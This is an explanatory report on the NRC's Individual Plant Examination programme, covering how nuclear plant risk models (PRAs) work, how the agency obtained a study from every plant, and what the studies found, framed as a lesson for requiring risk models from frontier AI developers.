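# Required risk models: the NRC's Individual Plant Examinations and frontier AI

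## Background: severe accidents, plant risk models and rated findings

The Individual Plant Examinations (IPEs) were searches for severe-accident weaknesses at American nuclear power plants. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses and inspects those plants, asked every plant for one in November 1988. The licensees, the companies that hold the operating licences, answered with probabilistic risk assessments (PRAs). A PRA is a model that lists the ways a system can fail badly and estimates how often each would happen and, in its fullest form, how much harm it would do. The NRC later built its own plant models and used them to judge how serious a safety lapse was. That history bears on whether governments should also make frontier AI developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models, build and maintain risk models.

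### Accidents outside the list

Reactor fuel keeps producing heat after the reactor shuts down, because radioactive material inside it continues to decay. The plant therefore has to keep cooling the core, which holds the fuel. If cooling stops for long enough, the fuel overheats and releases radioactive material into the reactor vessel. If the surrounding structures also fail, the material reaches the open air. The NRC's *Policy Statement on Severe Reactor Accidents Regarding Future Designs and Existing Plants* (1985) defines a severe accident as one that does substantial damage to the core, "whether or not there are serious offsite consequences".

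For decades, American nuclear safety rules relied mainly on a set of postulated accidents, called design-basis accidents. An applicant for a licence had to show that the plant could withstand them while keeping any radiation that reached the public within limits. The standard example was a sudden break in a large cooling pipe. Engineers sized the emergency equipment for that case and reasoned that it would also cope with a small break. The analysis mostly excluded worse accidents because they were considered extremely unlikely. In 1971 the Atomic Energy Commission, the NRC's predecessor, drew up a classification of accidents for environmental reviews, and the most severe kind became known as "Class 9" accidents. The NRC's *Nuclear Power Plant Accident Considerations Under the National Environmental Policy Act* still used that label when the agency revised its approach to these accidents after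 1979.

Such a list is inadequate because a plant can get into serious trouble when several ordinary failures happen at once. *Introduction to Probabilistic Risk Assessment*, an NRC training manual for inspectors, says that multiple failures often take a plant beyond its design basis and are in some cases more likely than single ones. The list also gives no frequencies, so knowing that a plant passes every case on it doesn't help anyone decide which of two weaknesses to fix first.

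The NRC's *Severe Accident Regulatory Decisions*, a history published in 2025, traces doubts about this arrangement to the 1960s. A 1957 government study had estimated upper bounds for the damage a large accident could do, but nobody could then estimate the probability of one. As proposed plants grew larger, the Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards, which advises the regulator on technical questions, began to worry about the containment, the heavy building around the reactor. Regulators had assumed that it would hold whatever happened inside. In 1967, a task force under William Ergen reported that a meltdown was improbable but conceded that a loss of coolant could breach the containment if the emergency cooling also failed. That concession and the committee's pressure for research led to a decision to estimate the probability of a severe accident.

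The result was the Reactor Safety Study of 1975 (WASH-1400), the first comprehensive PRA of nuclear plants. Its analysts modelled two reactors, Surry and Peach Bottom. Siu, Stutzke and colleagues (2016), in *Probabilistic Risk Assessment and Regulatory Decisionmaking*, credit it with overturning some settled opinions by showing that small pipe breaks, human error and equipment that nobody had classed as safety equipment could each matter more to risk than the large pipe break that dominated design reviews. The study was also one of the most disputed in the field. Three years later a review group, the Lewis Committee, found flaws in it but judged the methods the best available and recommended using them to decide where limited safety resources should go.

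On 28 March 1979 the second reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania lost coolant through a small opening. The large-break case on the list was supposed to cover accidents of this kind, but the operators misunderstood what was happening, and about half the fuel melted. The NRC's inquiry, led by the lawyer Mitchell Rogovin, concluded that the existing review process was not "good enough to pinpoint many important design weaknesses". A presidential commission called for continuing studies of the probabilities and consequences of accidents, including meltdowns.

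In October 1980 the NRC announced that it was considering a rule on how far plants should be designed to cope with damaged cores. It dropped the idea in August 1985 and issued the policy statement instead. The Commission concluded that existing plants "pose no undue risk to public health and safety" and saw no present basis for new general requirements on severe accidents. But in the same document it announced plans for a systematic search of every plant that had not already had a suitable one.

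These two positions are largely compatible. Each PRA of an individual plant had found weaknesses largely specific to that plant, and the owners had generally been able to fix them with cheap changes to procedures or minor changes to equipment. A rule for all plants is poorly suited to finding a fault that only one of them has. And if the repair is cheap, looking for the fault can be worthwhile even where the average risk is acceptable. Environmental groups had objected that the 1983 draft relied too heavily on PRA. The final statement kept engineering analysis and judgment as the main basis for reviewing new designs, with PRA as a complement. Three years later, the NRC made its request to existing plants in *Individual Plant Examination for Severe Accident Vulnerabilities* (1988), better known as Generic Letter 88-20.

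### How a plant risk model works

A PRA identifies what can go wrong and estimates how likely it is and what the consequences would be. Analysts begin with initiating events, such as a pipe break or the loss of power from the grid, which disrupt a plant's normal operation and require its safety systems to act.

For each group of similar initiating events, analysts draw an event tree. The tree starts from the initiating event and splits into a success branch and a failure branch at each system that should respond. Each complete path through the tree is an accident sequence, which ends with the plant in a safe state or with a damaged core. The NRC's training manual illustrates this with an instructor who has to reach a classroom in the morning. Sunrise is the initiating event. The alarm clock or a wake-up call has to work, then the car, then the lift or the stairs. The tree needs no branch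 for the wake-up call if the alarm clock rings, and none for the lift if the car breaks down. Analysts prune a plant's tree in the same way, keeping only the branches that change the outcome.

The event tree shows which systems must fail. To find out how a system could fail, analysts draw a fault tree, which starts from the failure and works backwards to its causes. The alarm clock stays silent if it has no power, if it gets no signal to ring, or if the buzzer is broken. The analysts then break down each cause until they reach events for which they have or can develop failure data. They use the tree to find minimal cut sets, the smallest combinations of faults that are enough to bring the system down. A broken buzzer is a minimal cut set by itself, so a broken buzzer together with a power cut is not minimal.

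Fault trees also reveal dependencies that are hard to see from the equipment alone. Two pumps may be in separate rooms but use the same cooling water or electrical supply. The most troublesome dependency is common-cause failure, in which one cause disables several components that were supposed to back each other up. The manual describes a plant where silt got into a water system that served much of the other safety equipment, making duplicate valves more likely to fail together.

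Suppose each of two pumps fails once in every 100 attempts to start it. If the failures are independent, both pumps fail together about once in 10,000 attempts. But if one in twenty of each pump's failures comes from a shared cause that stops both, they fail together about six times in 10,000. The second pump still helps, but far less than it would if the failures were independent.

Plant risk models also include the actions of operators, who can make an accident worse, as they did at Three Mile Island, or rescue a plant whose automatic systems have failed. According to the NRC's *Backgrounder on Probabilistic Risk Assessment*, analysts estimate the probability of a mistake from factors such as training, written procedures and the conditions the crew would face.

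How far the analysis runs depends on its level, and the NRC's *Probabilistic Risk Assessment (PRA)*, an explanatory page, sets out how each level feeds the next:

- **Level 1** follows accidents as far as damage to the core. Its main result is the core damage frequency (CDF), the estimated number of accidents per reactor-year that damage the core. A reactor-year is one reactor operating for one year.
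- **Level 2** takes the core-damage accidents from Level 1 and estimates how often radioactive material would escape from the plant, and how much.
- **Level 3** takes those releases and estimates injuries, cancers and contaminated land.

Uncertainty grows with each level of analysis. Engineers know a plant's protective systems well, but the behaviour of a melting core inside its containment is harder to predict, and a Level 3 result also depends on wind direction. Much of the NRC's everyday use of PRA therefore relies on core damage frequency, which measures a precursor to harm to people but is closely tied to things a plant's owner can change.

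### The core damage calculation

The arithmetic of a Level 1 PRA is simple, although the models are very large. For each sequence *i* that ends in core damage, the analyst multiplies the frequency of the initiating event by the probability of each failure that has to follow it. Adding up the sequences gives the total:

CDF = Σᵢ ( fᵢ × pᵢ,₁ × pᵢ,₂ × … × pᵢ,ₙ )

Here fᵢ is the number of times per year that the initiating event occurs, and each p is the conditional probability of a failure given everything that has already happened in the sequence. For example, a pump that almost always starts on an ordinary day may be much less dependable after hours without ventilation. Siu and colleagues note that a typical plant model contains thousands or even millions of sequences.

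One sequence at an imaginary plant, with invented numbers, is enough to show the method. The plant has two emergency diesel generators, which supply electricity when the grid fails.

| Step | Value | Running result |
|---|---|---|
| The plant loses grid power | 0.03 times a year | 0.03 a year |
| Both diesel generators fail | probability 0.003 | 0.00009 a year |
| Nobody restores power in time to save the core | probability 0.1 | 0.000009 a year |

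The result is nine core-damage accidents in a million reactor-years from this sequence. After the second step, the plant is in a station blackout, with neither grid power nor emergency alternating current. The figure of 0.003 is the probability that both machines fail, including from shared causes, so squaring the failure rate of one machine would not give the right value. Engineers can also use the model to estimate how changes to the plant would affect risk. If larger batteries gave the crew more time and cut the last probability from 0.1 to 0.05, the expected number of core-damage accidents from this sequence would fall by half.

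The invented rate of grid failure is close to the real one. *Analysis of Loss-of-Offsite-Power Events 2023 Update* (Johnson and Ma, 2024) estimates an American average of about 0.024 losses of offsite power per year of reactor operation for 2009 to 2023. The estimated rate varies widely between plants, from roughly 0.001 to 0.07, which is a good reason to model each plant separately.

Nine in a million is a plausible result. Siu and colleagues collected recent estimates for 61 American reactors, covering events that start inside and outside the plant, and found total frequencies between about four in a million and one in 10,000 per reactor-year. The median was about five in 100,000, so the imaginary blackout sequence would make up a little under a fifth of the total at a median plant. These figures don't predict when an accident will happen. A frequency of nine in a million corresponds to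 an average wait of about 111,000 years, but the accident could come in the first year, and a long period without one does not make it more likely.

After three reactors at Fukushima in Japan melted down in 2011, critics pointed out that counting real accidents gives much higher figures than PRAs do. Siu and colleagues estimate that one core-damage accident in about 3,840 reactor-years of American operation implies a rate of about three in 10,000 per reactor-year, some six times the median of the PRA estimates. But a single accident is weak evidence, and the plausible range around that rate, from one in 100,000 to eight in 10,000, includes the PRA median. Counting also treats all plants as identical and unchanged since the 1970s, although owners altered them a good deal after Three Mile Island. Siu and colleagues were defending their own agency's methods, but they accept that a large gap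 should make modellers re-examine their habits. More basically, the count doesn't help a regulator judge one defect at one plant, because it is the same whether or not the diesels work.

### Findings and ratings

Inspectors make such judgments constantly. A finding is a shortcoming in safety performance that an inspector or auditor has identified and documented, such as a diesel generator having a faulty part for three months. A significance rating is the grade the regulator gives the finding, and it determines how strongly the regulator responds. One way to set the grade is by added risk, which is the core damage frequency with the defect minus the frequency without it. Both frequencies come from the same model of the plant, so many of the model's errors affect them alike, and the difference is less sensitive to those errors than either frequency is. The risk added by the faulty part depends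 on how often the plant loses the grid, whether the second diesel had the same fault, and how quickly the crew could have restored power, all of which are in the plant's model. The NRC therefore rates findings with plant-specific models. *Watching trends* (Wald, 2023) describes a set of these models that Idaho National Laboratory builds for the NRC independently of the licensees.

Regulators of frontier AI may soon have audit findings but no risk models for rating them. An auditor can establish that a developer skipped a safety test or left a safeguard switched off. Rating that lapse by the risk it added would require estimating which serious harms it made more likely, by how much, and what other protections remained. An AI risk model, which traces paths from an AI system to serious harm and estimates the likelihood and size of that harm, could in principle supply these estimates. Regulators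 have no AI risk model comparable to a plant PRA, and the question is whether they should require developers to build one.

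## How the NRC obtained a risk study from every plant

In 1988 many American licensees had a PRA of their plant, but others had none. To obtain a study of every plant, the NRC sent Generic Letter 88-20 on 23 November 1988 to every company that held an operating licence or construction permit for a power reactor. The NRC asked for the information under a power it already had, without adding to the safety rules, and the companies had to answer under oath.

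### A request with legal force

Section 50.54(f) of the NRC's regulations requires a licensee to submit written statements, signed under oath or affirmation, whenever the Commission asks for them. The Commission uses them to decide whether to modify, suspend or revoke the licence. According to the NRC's *Draft Supporting Statement for Collection of Information Under Oath or Affirmation*, the NRC usually asks when its staff have noticed a possible problem at one or more plants and need facts to judge whether the problem is serious enough for an order. Licensees therefore had to answer the 1988 letter, although it was worded as a request. The NRC could press them to answer because it could revoke their licences, so a regulator that issues no licences would need some other sanction.

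The regulation also restrains the NRC. Unless the agency is checking that a plant complies with its existing licence terms, it has to write down its reasons beforehand and show that the potential safety significance justifies the work. The NRC used this power much more broadly in the 1988 letter than in an earlier request. *Safety Concerns Associated with Pipe Breaks in the BWR Scram System*, a 1981 generic letter, gave licensees 45 days to evaluate whether one set of accident sequences applied to their reactors. Generic Letter 88-20 asked for an examination of the whole plant and allowed three years.

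In July 1988 NRC staff told a subcommittee of the Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards that they preferred a PRA, or a broader safety assessment built on one, but would not insist. According to the NRC's *ACRS Subcommittee Meeting Summary/Minutes for the Severe Accidents* (1988), this was because a letter under section 50.54(f) can specify the information a licensee must supply, but it can't specify the methodology.

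The NRC could have prescribed a method by rule, but general rules were a poor fit for faults peculiar to single plants. It had already found this with the systems that remove heat from the core after shutdown. It had considered requiring a dedicated extra system at every plant, concluded that this would not be cost-effective, and folded the issue into the examinations. To order repairs by rule, the NRC would also have had to show that their benefits justified their costs, and nobody could estimate the benefits before finding the faults. The agency had to justify only the burden of answering if it sent a request for information instead. The industry did not resist, and its representative body, the Nuclear Management and Resources Council, had urged the NRC in May 1988 to issue the letter so that utilities could begin.

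### What licensees had to do

The letter gave the examination four purposes. Each licensee was to:

- develop an appreciation of how severe accidents behave;
- understand the most likely severe accidents at its own plant;
- gain a more quantitative understanding of the overall probabilities of core damage and radioactive releases;
- reduce those probabilities, if necessary, by changing equipment and procedures.

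In *Comments on NUREG-1560, Vol. 1, Draft*, the engineers Kukielka and Jebsen (1997) objected that the NRC's draft summary of the programme presented it mainly as a search for vulnerabilities. They thought the real strength of a plant risk study was the process of working through the plant, and that the final figures were perhaps its least useful product.

Licensees could choose among three methods. The first was a PRA of at least Level 1, using current methods and information, plus an analysis of how the containment would perform. The second came from the Industry Degraded Core Rulemaking (IDCOR) programme, which the industry had set up to study severe accidents. A licensee that used it had to adopt improvements specified by NRC staff and analyse the containment separately. The third was any other systematic method that the staff accepted.

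In May 1988 the Advisory Committee had recommended that the NRC go further and require a Level 2 PRA of every plant. The staff replied that they had no basis for refusing the IDCOR method because, once improved, it satisfied the Commission's policy. They encouraged PRAs rather than requiring them. In its letter to the companies, the NRC pointed out that a PRA could support a request to relax a plant's operating limits, help with renewing its licence, or show that a requirement suited to other plants wasn't justified at that one. A company with an existing PRA could reuse it after certifying that it matched the current plant and that the company's own staff had been sufficiently involved. A company that planned a new Level 2 or Level 3 study could ask for extra time.

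The NRC's 1988 letter required an answer from plant owners, and a PRA was one accepted way of producing it. Later accounts often simplify this into a requirement to do a PRA. For example, the Union of Concerned Scientists wrote in a critical report that the NRC "requires plant owners to perform the calculations", which is too strong as a description of the letter. It also complained that the NRC had set no minimum standards for the calculations. The letter did name three handbooks whose procedures the staff would consider adequate. It went no further partly because the NRC's legal route did not let it prescribe a PRA, which left it poorly placed to prescribe how to do one.

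In practice, licensees usually chose PRA. *Core Damage Frequency (Reactor Design) Perspectives Based on IPE Results*, by Camp, Dingman and colleagues, reviews 75 submissions covering 108 reactors, treats PRA as the normal basis of the examinations, and plots a core damage frequency for each reactor. But at least one licensee took the third option. According to Kukielka and Jebsen, the study of the Susquehanna plant in Pennsylvania used an "other systematic method" that the NRC had accepted, and its results can't be compared directly with those of a conventional PRA. Its analysts calculated frequencies, but they also required every accident sequence, however rare, to meet engineering criteria for equipment, procedures and operator actions. Kukielka and Jebsen still call the result a PRA model, so it is roughly true that every licensee ended up with a PRA, if a hybrid counts.

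The NRC was more insistent about who did the work. It asked each licensee to use its own staff "to the maximum extent possible", so that what they learned would go into the plant's procedures and training. Engineers who knew the plant's design and controls were to take part in the analysis, trace the leading contributors to core damage to their causes, and evaluate possible improvements. People who had not produced the study then had to check its documentation and results. In its letter, the NRC asked only for an independent in-house review, so these reviewers could be colleagues from the same company.

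Licensees documented each study in two tiers. They sent the NRC the first, which included the event trees, the fault trees for the systems that contributed most to core damage, the estimated core damage frequency, the likelihood of a large release and a list of planned improvements. They kept the second, which held the remaining trees, plant inspection notes and everything else an auditor would need, until the licence ended or newer documents replaced it. The NRC therefore obtained a detailed account of each study but not a working model.

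Licensees also had to describe any accident sequence that contributed at least one core-damage accident in a million reactor-years, or at least 5% of the plant's total. The imaginary blackout sequence in the previous section, at nine in a million, would have qualified. But the NRC warned that these thresholds determined only what licensees had to report, not which weaknesses counted as "vulnerabilities". The Advisory Committee's subcommittee had asked the staff for better definitions of that term and several others, including "severe accident" and "core damage". The letter largely left each licensee to decide which weaknesses deserved correction.

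For the government's paperwork clearance, the NRC estimated that each response would take an average of 8,100 person-hours over three years. That is about four person-years, or one and a third people working full time until the deadline. It seems modest for a model with thousands of accident sequences, although the average included licensees that already had a PRA. How much time and money the studies actually took is much less clear. In 1995 the NRC asked licensees to volunteer figures for staff time and money, but only for responding to a later supplement to the letter.

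### What the NRC could do with the answers

The licensee first decided which vulnerabilities were worth correcting. The NRC expected it to correct those quickly and report the changes. NRC staff then assessed the licensee's search for vulnerabilities and its conclusions. This assessment could end in three ways.

| NRC's conclusion | Consequence | Role of cost |
|---|---|---|
| The plant must change to meet existing regulations | The NRC requires the change | Matters only in choosing between alternatives |
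| The plant complies, but a change would add substantial protection | The NRC recommends the change and supplies an analysis to support it | The benefit must be worth the cost |
| The plant complies, and further changes would add little or cost too much | The NRC suggests nothing unless significant new safety information appears | Can rule out a change |

The middle row reflects the backfit rule, section 50.109 of the regulations. A backfit is a change to a plant, its procedures or its organisation that follows from a new or reinterpreted NRC requirement. eCFR's *Backfitting* allows the Commission to impose one only if it finds "a substantial increase in the overall protection" of the public or of national security that justifies the direct and indirect costs. The analysis can cover the change in risk to the public, workers' exposure to radiation, the cost of installation and downtime, and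 any complexity the change adds to the plant.

The NRC doesn't have to pass the cost test when it is enforcing an existing requirement, and it must order a change, whatever the cost, if the public would otherwise lack adequate protection. This version of the rule was in force in July 2026, but it may change because an executive order of May 2025 required the NRC to review and wholly revise its regulations.

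Risk models affected this test as well as the search that preceded it. Later NRC guidance ties the word "substantial" to the size of the reduction in core damage frequency, so a disputed assumption in the model can decide whether a repair is worth making. This happened with the emergency diesel generators at Susquehanna. At first, the plant would black out if it lost grid power and certain pairs of diesels failed. The owner changed the design so that all four had to fail. Kukielka and Jebsen report that, under the usual assumptions about common-cause failure, the estimated benefit would not have justified the cost. If one cause is likely to disable all four diesels together, protecting the plant against the loss of two achieves little. The plant's own failure records suggested that such shared failures were unlikely, and on those figures the change was worthwhile. But the two engineers were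 defending the Susquehanna study against the NRC's criticism, and the records of four machines may be too short to show a rare shared fault.

The agency also told licensees how a plant could reach "closure" on severe accidents. Its owner had to complete the examination and make the justified repairs, set up a framework for managing severe accidents, and carry out any general containment improvements that the Commission approved. The NRC would not require major changes to containments until it had finished its work on those improvements, so licensees did not risk paying for the same modification twice. An accepted examination could also settle older safety issues at that plant. These were good reasons to cooperate, but they suited a one-time study, and in the letter the NRC did not ask licensees to keep their models up to date afterwards.

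### Guidance first, earthquakes later

The NRC expected licensees to begin their studies after it had finalized its guidance, not as soon as the letter arrived. It published draft guidance in January 1989, held a workshop from 28 February to 2 March, and revised the guidance in response to comments. Supplement 1 to the letter, the NRC's *Initiation of The Individual Plant Examination For Severe Accident Vulnerabilities* (1989), announced the final version on 29 August. Each licensee had 60 days from the official notice to name its method and propose a schedule. The three years allowed for the study, counted from the final guidance, ended in the late summer of 1992.

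These first examinations covered only events that began inside the plant, including floods from its own pipes. The Advisory Committee's subcommittee objected to leaving earthquakes and other external events for later, because earlier PRAs had found them to be major contributors to risk. NRC staff acknowledged in their slides that PRAs had found high risks from some external events, but they also listed large uncertainties about how often such events occur and the need for methods to evaluate them. The staff also judged that a repair prompted by the first examination was unlikely to make a plant more vulnerable to external events.

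An NRC steering group worked on the scope and methods from December 1987 to May 1990. Chen, Chokshi and colleagues, in *Procedural and Submittal Guidance for the Individual Plant Examination of External Events*, turned its recommendations into instructions, which went through a public draft and another workshop. On 28 June 1991 the agency issued Supplement 4, the NRC's *Individual Plant Examination of External Events (IPEEE) for Severe Accident Vulnerabilities* (1991). It asked licensees to examine five hazards:

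- earthquakes;
- fires inside the plant;
- high winds and tornadoes;
- external floods;
- accidents in transport or at nearby facilities.

Chen and colleagues had also considered hazards such as meteorites, satellite debris and forest fires, but the staff left these off the general list. Each licensee still had to check for dangers specific to its site, such as a nearby volcano.

The IPEEE gave licensees even more freedom over method than the IPE had. For earthquakes, they could do a seismic PRA or, except at sites with high seismic activity, use a seismic margin method. In a margin study, engineers choose a reference earthquake and check whether enough equipment would survive it to shut the reactor down and keep it cool. This can reveal a badly anchored tank without estimating how often the tank would fail. For wind, floods and transport accidents, a plant that met the NRC's 1975 design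 review criteria usually needed no further analysis. The NRC's stated aim was accordingly a "qualitative" understanding of the chance of core damage, whereas the IPE's had been a "more quantitative" one. Of 75 submissions, 28 used a seismic PRA. Most plants therefore finished the programme without an estimated core damage frequency for earthquakes, and it is even less accurate to say that the NRC required PRAs for the IPEEE than for the IPEs.

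Supplement 5, the NRC's *Individual Plant Examination of External Events for Severe Accident Vulnerabilities* (1995), then reduced the seismic work. Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory had consulted its experts again, and its new estimates of earthquake hazard in the central and eastern United States were lower than those of 1989. The Nuclear Energy Institute, the industry's lobby group, argued that most plants assigned a medium-sized study should do a smaller one, and seven licensees told the NRC they intended to revise their commitments. After a contractor's study, a workshop and a public draft, the agency let licensees skip evaluating the strength of components inside the reactor vessel and, at many plants, failures of the surrounding soil. It still required them to examine items that experience had shown to be weak, including unreinforced masonry walls, flat-bottomed tanks and certain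 electrical relays.

The reduction had a technical basis, but cost also mattered. The NRC wrote that the changes would preserve the integrity of the process "while reducing cost". It rejected one suggestion from some industry commenters, who wanted to sort plants by an absolute level of risk. The staff replied that the estimates were too uncertain for this, because a small change in the threshold or in the calculated frequencies would have moved many plants between categories.

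### The timetable in practice

By March 1996 the programme was well behind its early schedule. Taylor (1996), in *Status of the IPE and IPEEE Programs*, told the Commissioners that the staff had finished reviewing 45 of the 75 IPE submissions. The other dates in the table come from the letter and its supplements, the 1988 minutes and later NRC documents.

| Step | Planned date | What happened |
|---|---|---|
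| Issue the generic letter | July 1988 | November 1988 |
| Receive licensees' plans for their studies | About four months after the letter | Due 60 days after the notice of final guidance in August 1989 |
| Settle methods for external events | About 18 months from July 1988 | June 1991 |
| Publish a report on the IPE results | Mid-1995 | Draft in November 1996, final version in December 1997 |
| Finish reviewing the IPEs | June 1996 | 30 reviews still open in March 1996, the last expected by September |
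| Finish reviewing the IPEEEs | 1998 | Final report on the programme completed in September 2001 |

Much of the delay arose after the studies had reached the NRC. Of the 30 open reviews, 20 were waiting for the agency to complete its written evaluation and ten were waiting for licensees to answer the staff's questions. Taylor reported that several licensees had asked for more time because of growing demands on their PRA staff. The NRC also depended on scarce specialists. Contractors did the basic review of each submission, and a board of NRC staff and consultants audited their work. The reviewers checked whether the licensee's method could find vulnerabilities, whether the information was complete and whether the results were reasonable, which is less demanding than checking that the numbers were right.

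Even so, the staff could not conclude that three of the first 45 submissions, those for Dresden, Quad Cities and Zion in Illinois, met the intent of the letter. They accepted the other 42. Reviewing revised studies then added to the backlog.

The external-events programme was further behind. The NRC had received about half of the IPEEE submissions by March 1996 and expected the last in December 1997. Four reviews were nearly complete and 20 more were under way, but budget cuts had forced the staff to reconsider the remaining reviews. Every operating plant eventually submitted an analysis. The agency published its account of the results, *Perspectives Gained From the Individual Plant Examination of External Events (IPEEE) Program*, in April 2002, more than 13 years after the original letter.

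## What the plant studies found and how far their numbers could be trusted

Nearly every licensee that examined its plant found something worth improving, and many of the remedies were cheap. The studies' core damage frequencies are less reliable. Analysts chose their own methods, data and definitions, so the figures for two plants could differ because of those choices rather than any real difference between the plants.

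In NUREG-1560, the NRC brought together the examinations of events that start inside a plant. The final version, *Individual plant examination program* (1997), covers all 75 submittals.

### Results by reactor type

American plants use two main kinds of reactor. In a boiling water reactor, the water that cools the core turns to steam and drives the turbine. In a pressurised water reactor, high pressure keeps that water liquid, and its heat boils a separate supply of water in steam generators. Camp and colleagues found that boiling water reactors had lower core damage frequencies on average, but the two ranges overlapped considerably.

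| Reactor type | Core damage frequency | Accidents that contributed most |
|---|---|---|
| Boiling water | Lower on average. Most results lay within a factor of ten, with a few outliers. | Station blackout; transients in which pumps fail to inject water; transients in which the plant cannot get rid of decay heat |
| Pressurised water | Higher on average. Westinghouse plants with three coolant loops generally had the highest figures and Babcock & Wilcox plants the lowest. | Transients; loss-of-coolant accidents; station blackout |

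A transient is a disturbance that does not begin with a leak, such as the loss of the normal water supply to the steam generators.

*Failing the Grade*, a critical report from the Union of Concerned Scientists (Lochbaum, 2000), gives core-damage estimates for two Tennessee plants. The estimate for Sequoyah was one accident in 26,525 reactor-years, and the original estimate for Watts Bar was one in 3,030. The NRC's benchmark of one in 10,000 lies between them.

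Boiling water reactors did better partly because they have more systems that can put water into the vessel. Their operators can also lower the pressure more easily, which lets them use low-pressure pumps. In many pressurised water reactors, the seals of the main coolant pumps can leak if they lose cooling. The crew then has to replace the escaping water as well as remove heat, and at some plants the fault that stopped the seal cooling could also disable the pumps needed to replace the water. The low figures for Babcock & Wilcox plants depended partly on the industry's belief that the seal most of them used was less prone to damage.

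Shared services such as cooling water, electricity and ventilation explained much of the variation between plants. No single accident sequence dominated the results. Among pressurised water reactors, the gap between the highest and lowest groups was about as large as the spread within either group, so the manufacturer was a poor guide to a plant's risk.

### Few vulnerabilities, many repairs

Licensees had to decide for themselves what counted as a vulnerability. The draft of NUREG-1560, the NRC's *Individual Plant Examination Program* (1996), describes four broad approaches.

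| Basis for declaring a vulnerability | Approximate share of plants |
|---|---|
| Industry guidelines on the frequency of a group of similar accident sequences, or its share of the total | 20% |
| The NRC's benchmarks for core damage and large releases | 25% |
| Share of the core damage frequency, usually with no fixed threshold | 25% |
| No stated definition | 30% |

Licensees that took the same approach could still reach different answers. The industry guidelines called for the strongest response when a group of accident sequences exceeded one core-damage accident in 10,000 reactor-years or made up more than half of the plant's total core-damage frequency. Some licensees dropped the second test, arguing that a large share of a small frequency was not a vulnerability. The Tennessee Valley Authority, which runs Sequoyah and Watts Bar, started from the NRC's benchmark of one in 10,000 but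 set its own threshold at five in 10,000. The original estimate for Watts Bar, about 3.3 in 10,000, was above the benchmark but below the owner's threshold. The licensee of Turkey Point in Florida considered only weaknesses for which it had the highest confidence in its results.

Only 19 licensees explicitly declared a vulnerability, four with boiling water reactors and 15 with pressurised water reactors. One of them, at the FitzPatrick plant in New York, had not defined the term.

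The small number is a poor measure of how many weaknesses there were. After a large leak, a pressurised water reactor's emergency pumps draw first from a storage tank and then from water collected at the bottom of the containment. At 35 plants, operators had to make some or all of that switch by hand. Camp and colleagues report that the switch was ranked among the important human actions in about 80% of those plants' studies. Yet according to the NRC, only three licensees, those of Summer, Haddam Neck and Millstone 3, classed its failure as a vulnerability.

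Nearly all licensees identified possible improvements. At Hope Creek in New Jersey, analysts found that if ventilation failed in the rooms holding electrical switchgear, the plant would eventually lose power and its means of removing heat. The weakness was real, and the owner addressed it at little cost by writing a procedure for cooling the rooms another way. The calculated core damage frequency fell by a factor of 100, though that figure assumes the crew would carry out the procedure in time.

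Calvert Cliffs in Maryland had two steam-driven pumps to feed its steam generators in an emergency. Maintenance on either pump's steam valve put both pumps out of service. The owner added manual valves so that workers could isolate one pump and leave the other available. At Kewaunee in Wisconsin, the analysts realised that a flood in the basement of the turbine building could burst through doors into areas containing safety equipment. The remedy was to change the direction the doors swung.

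Licensees did not always fix the vulnerabilities they declared. The owner of Millstone 1 in Connecticut offered no remedy for two of the operator errors it had listed. The licensee of Summer in South Carolina proposed to cover most of its vulnerabilities in future guidelines for managing severe accidents. Even so, the NRC concluded that the changes plants did make had benefited safety across the industry and might not have happened without the examinations.

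### Earthquakes and fires

The later examinations of external events and fires had similar results, with few declared vulnerabilities and many improvements. The 28 seismic PRAs covered 41 reactors. Another 45 submissions, covering 65 reactors, used the simpler margin method, and two relied on site-specific programmes. The NRC grouped the reactors into 70 submittals and found that most seismic PRAs gave core damage frequencies between one in a million and one in 10,000 reactor-years.

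Margin studies estimated the strongest shaking that engineers could be highly confident a plant would withstand. Results from the 36 more extensive studies ranged from 0.12 g to at least 0.3 g, where g is the acceleration due to gravity. With proposed improvements included, every plant's result at least matched the earthquake it was designed for, and most exceeded it.

Almost all licensees reported no seismic vulnerabilities, but 70% of plants proposed improvements. Engineers had walked through every plant looking for weak points, and many of the problems they found were easy to fix. Some licensees anchored equipment more firmly, replaced missing bolts or tied down gas bottles that an earthquake could throw about.

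Estimated core damage frequencies from fire ranged from about four in 100 million to two in 10,000 per reactor-year, a factor of 5,000. In about a quarter of the submittals, the fire estimate exceeded the total for internal events in the plant's earlier study. Many licensees said they had little confidence in their fire estimates, and several described them as conservative. Licensees had more success in showing where the danger was, which in most cases was where something that could start a large fire stood close to important equipment or cables. They identified about 240 improvements to reduce fire risk, of which about 60% concerned procedures and training and the rest changed equipment.

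Only two licensees declared fire vulnerabilities. One rerouted control cables in the turbine building of Millstone 2. The other, at Quad Cities in Illinois, repeated its analysis in more detail and concluded that the vulnerabilities it had reported did not exist. The first study had underestimated existing equipment and what operators could do. The second study also counted some improvements the owner had since made to the plant, so the better result came partly from new assumptions and partly from those improvements.

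### What the reviewers checked

Reviewers of the external-events studies, like those of the earlier examinations, judged each licensee's process rather than its numbers. The NRC states that the reviews "did not attempt to validate or verify" the results.

Reviewers first read every submittal and put questions to the licensee. They checked whether the methods, assumptions and results were reasonable but did not examine the supporting calculations, which the licensee kept. If they could not decide whether a study met the programme's aims, or if its results were extremely high or low, they visited the plant, read the supporting documents and interviewed staff. Only four plants received this second-stage review. A board of specialists also looked for errors that might hide a vulnerability, but a wrong figure that looked ordinary had a good chance of going unnoticed.

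Reviewers still found several weaknesses in the seismic studies. Analysts need to know how often strong shaking occurs and how its energy is distributed across vibration frequencies, but in many studies they took these two inputs from inconsistent sources. The reviewers also sampled calculations of how much shaking a component could survive. Some were good, but others lacked documentation or used unrealistic estimates of uncertainty, and their quality depended significantly on the analyst's experience.

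Another shortcut made some results less useful. Analysts often set aside strong components early and represented all of them in the model with a single imaginary one. This was probably harmless when the imaginary component contributed little to risk. In some studies, however, it was a leading contributor, and the owner could not tell which real component to strengthen.

### Differences between plants and between models

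Some of the variation between studies came from real differences in equipment. A plant with several sources of emergency power is less exposed to blackout than one with few, and a plant that switches its pumps automatically does not depend on an operator to do it. Camp and colleagues traced the rest to modelling assumptions and the values analysts put into the models.

Licensees defined core damage differently. Kukielka and Jebsen note that many counted a core as damaged once water fell below the top of the fuel, while others waited until the fuel reached 2,200°F (about 1,200°C). At Susquehanna, two small pumps could protect the fuel at high pressure even though the water stayed below the top of the fuel for about two hours. This accident would count as core damage under the first definition but as a successful recovery under the second.

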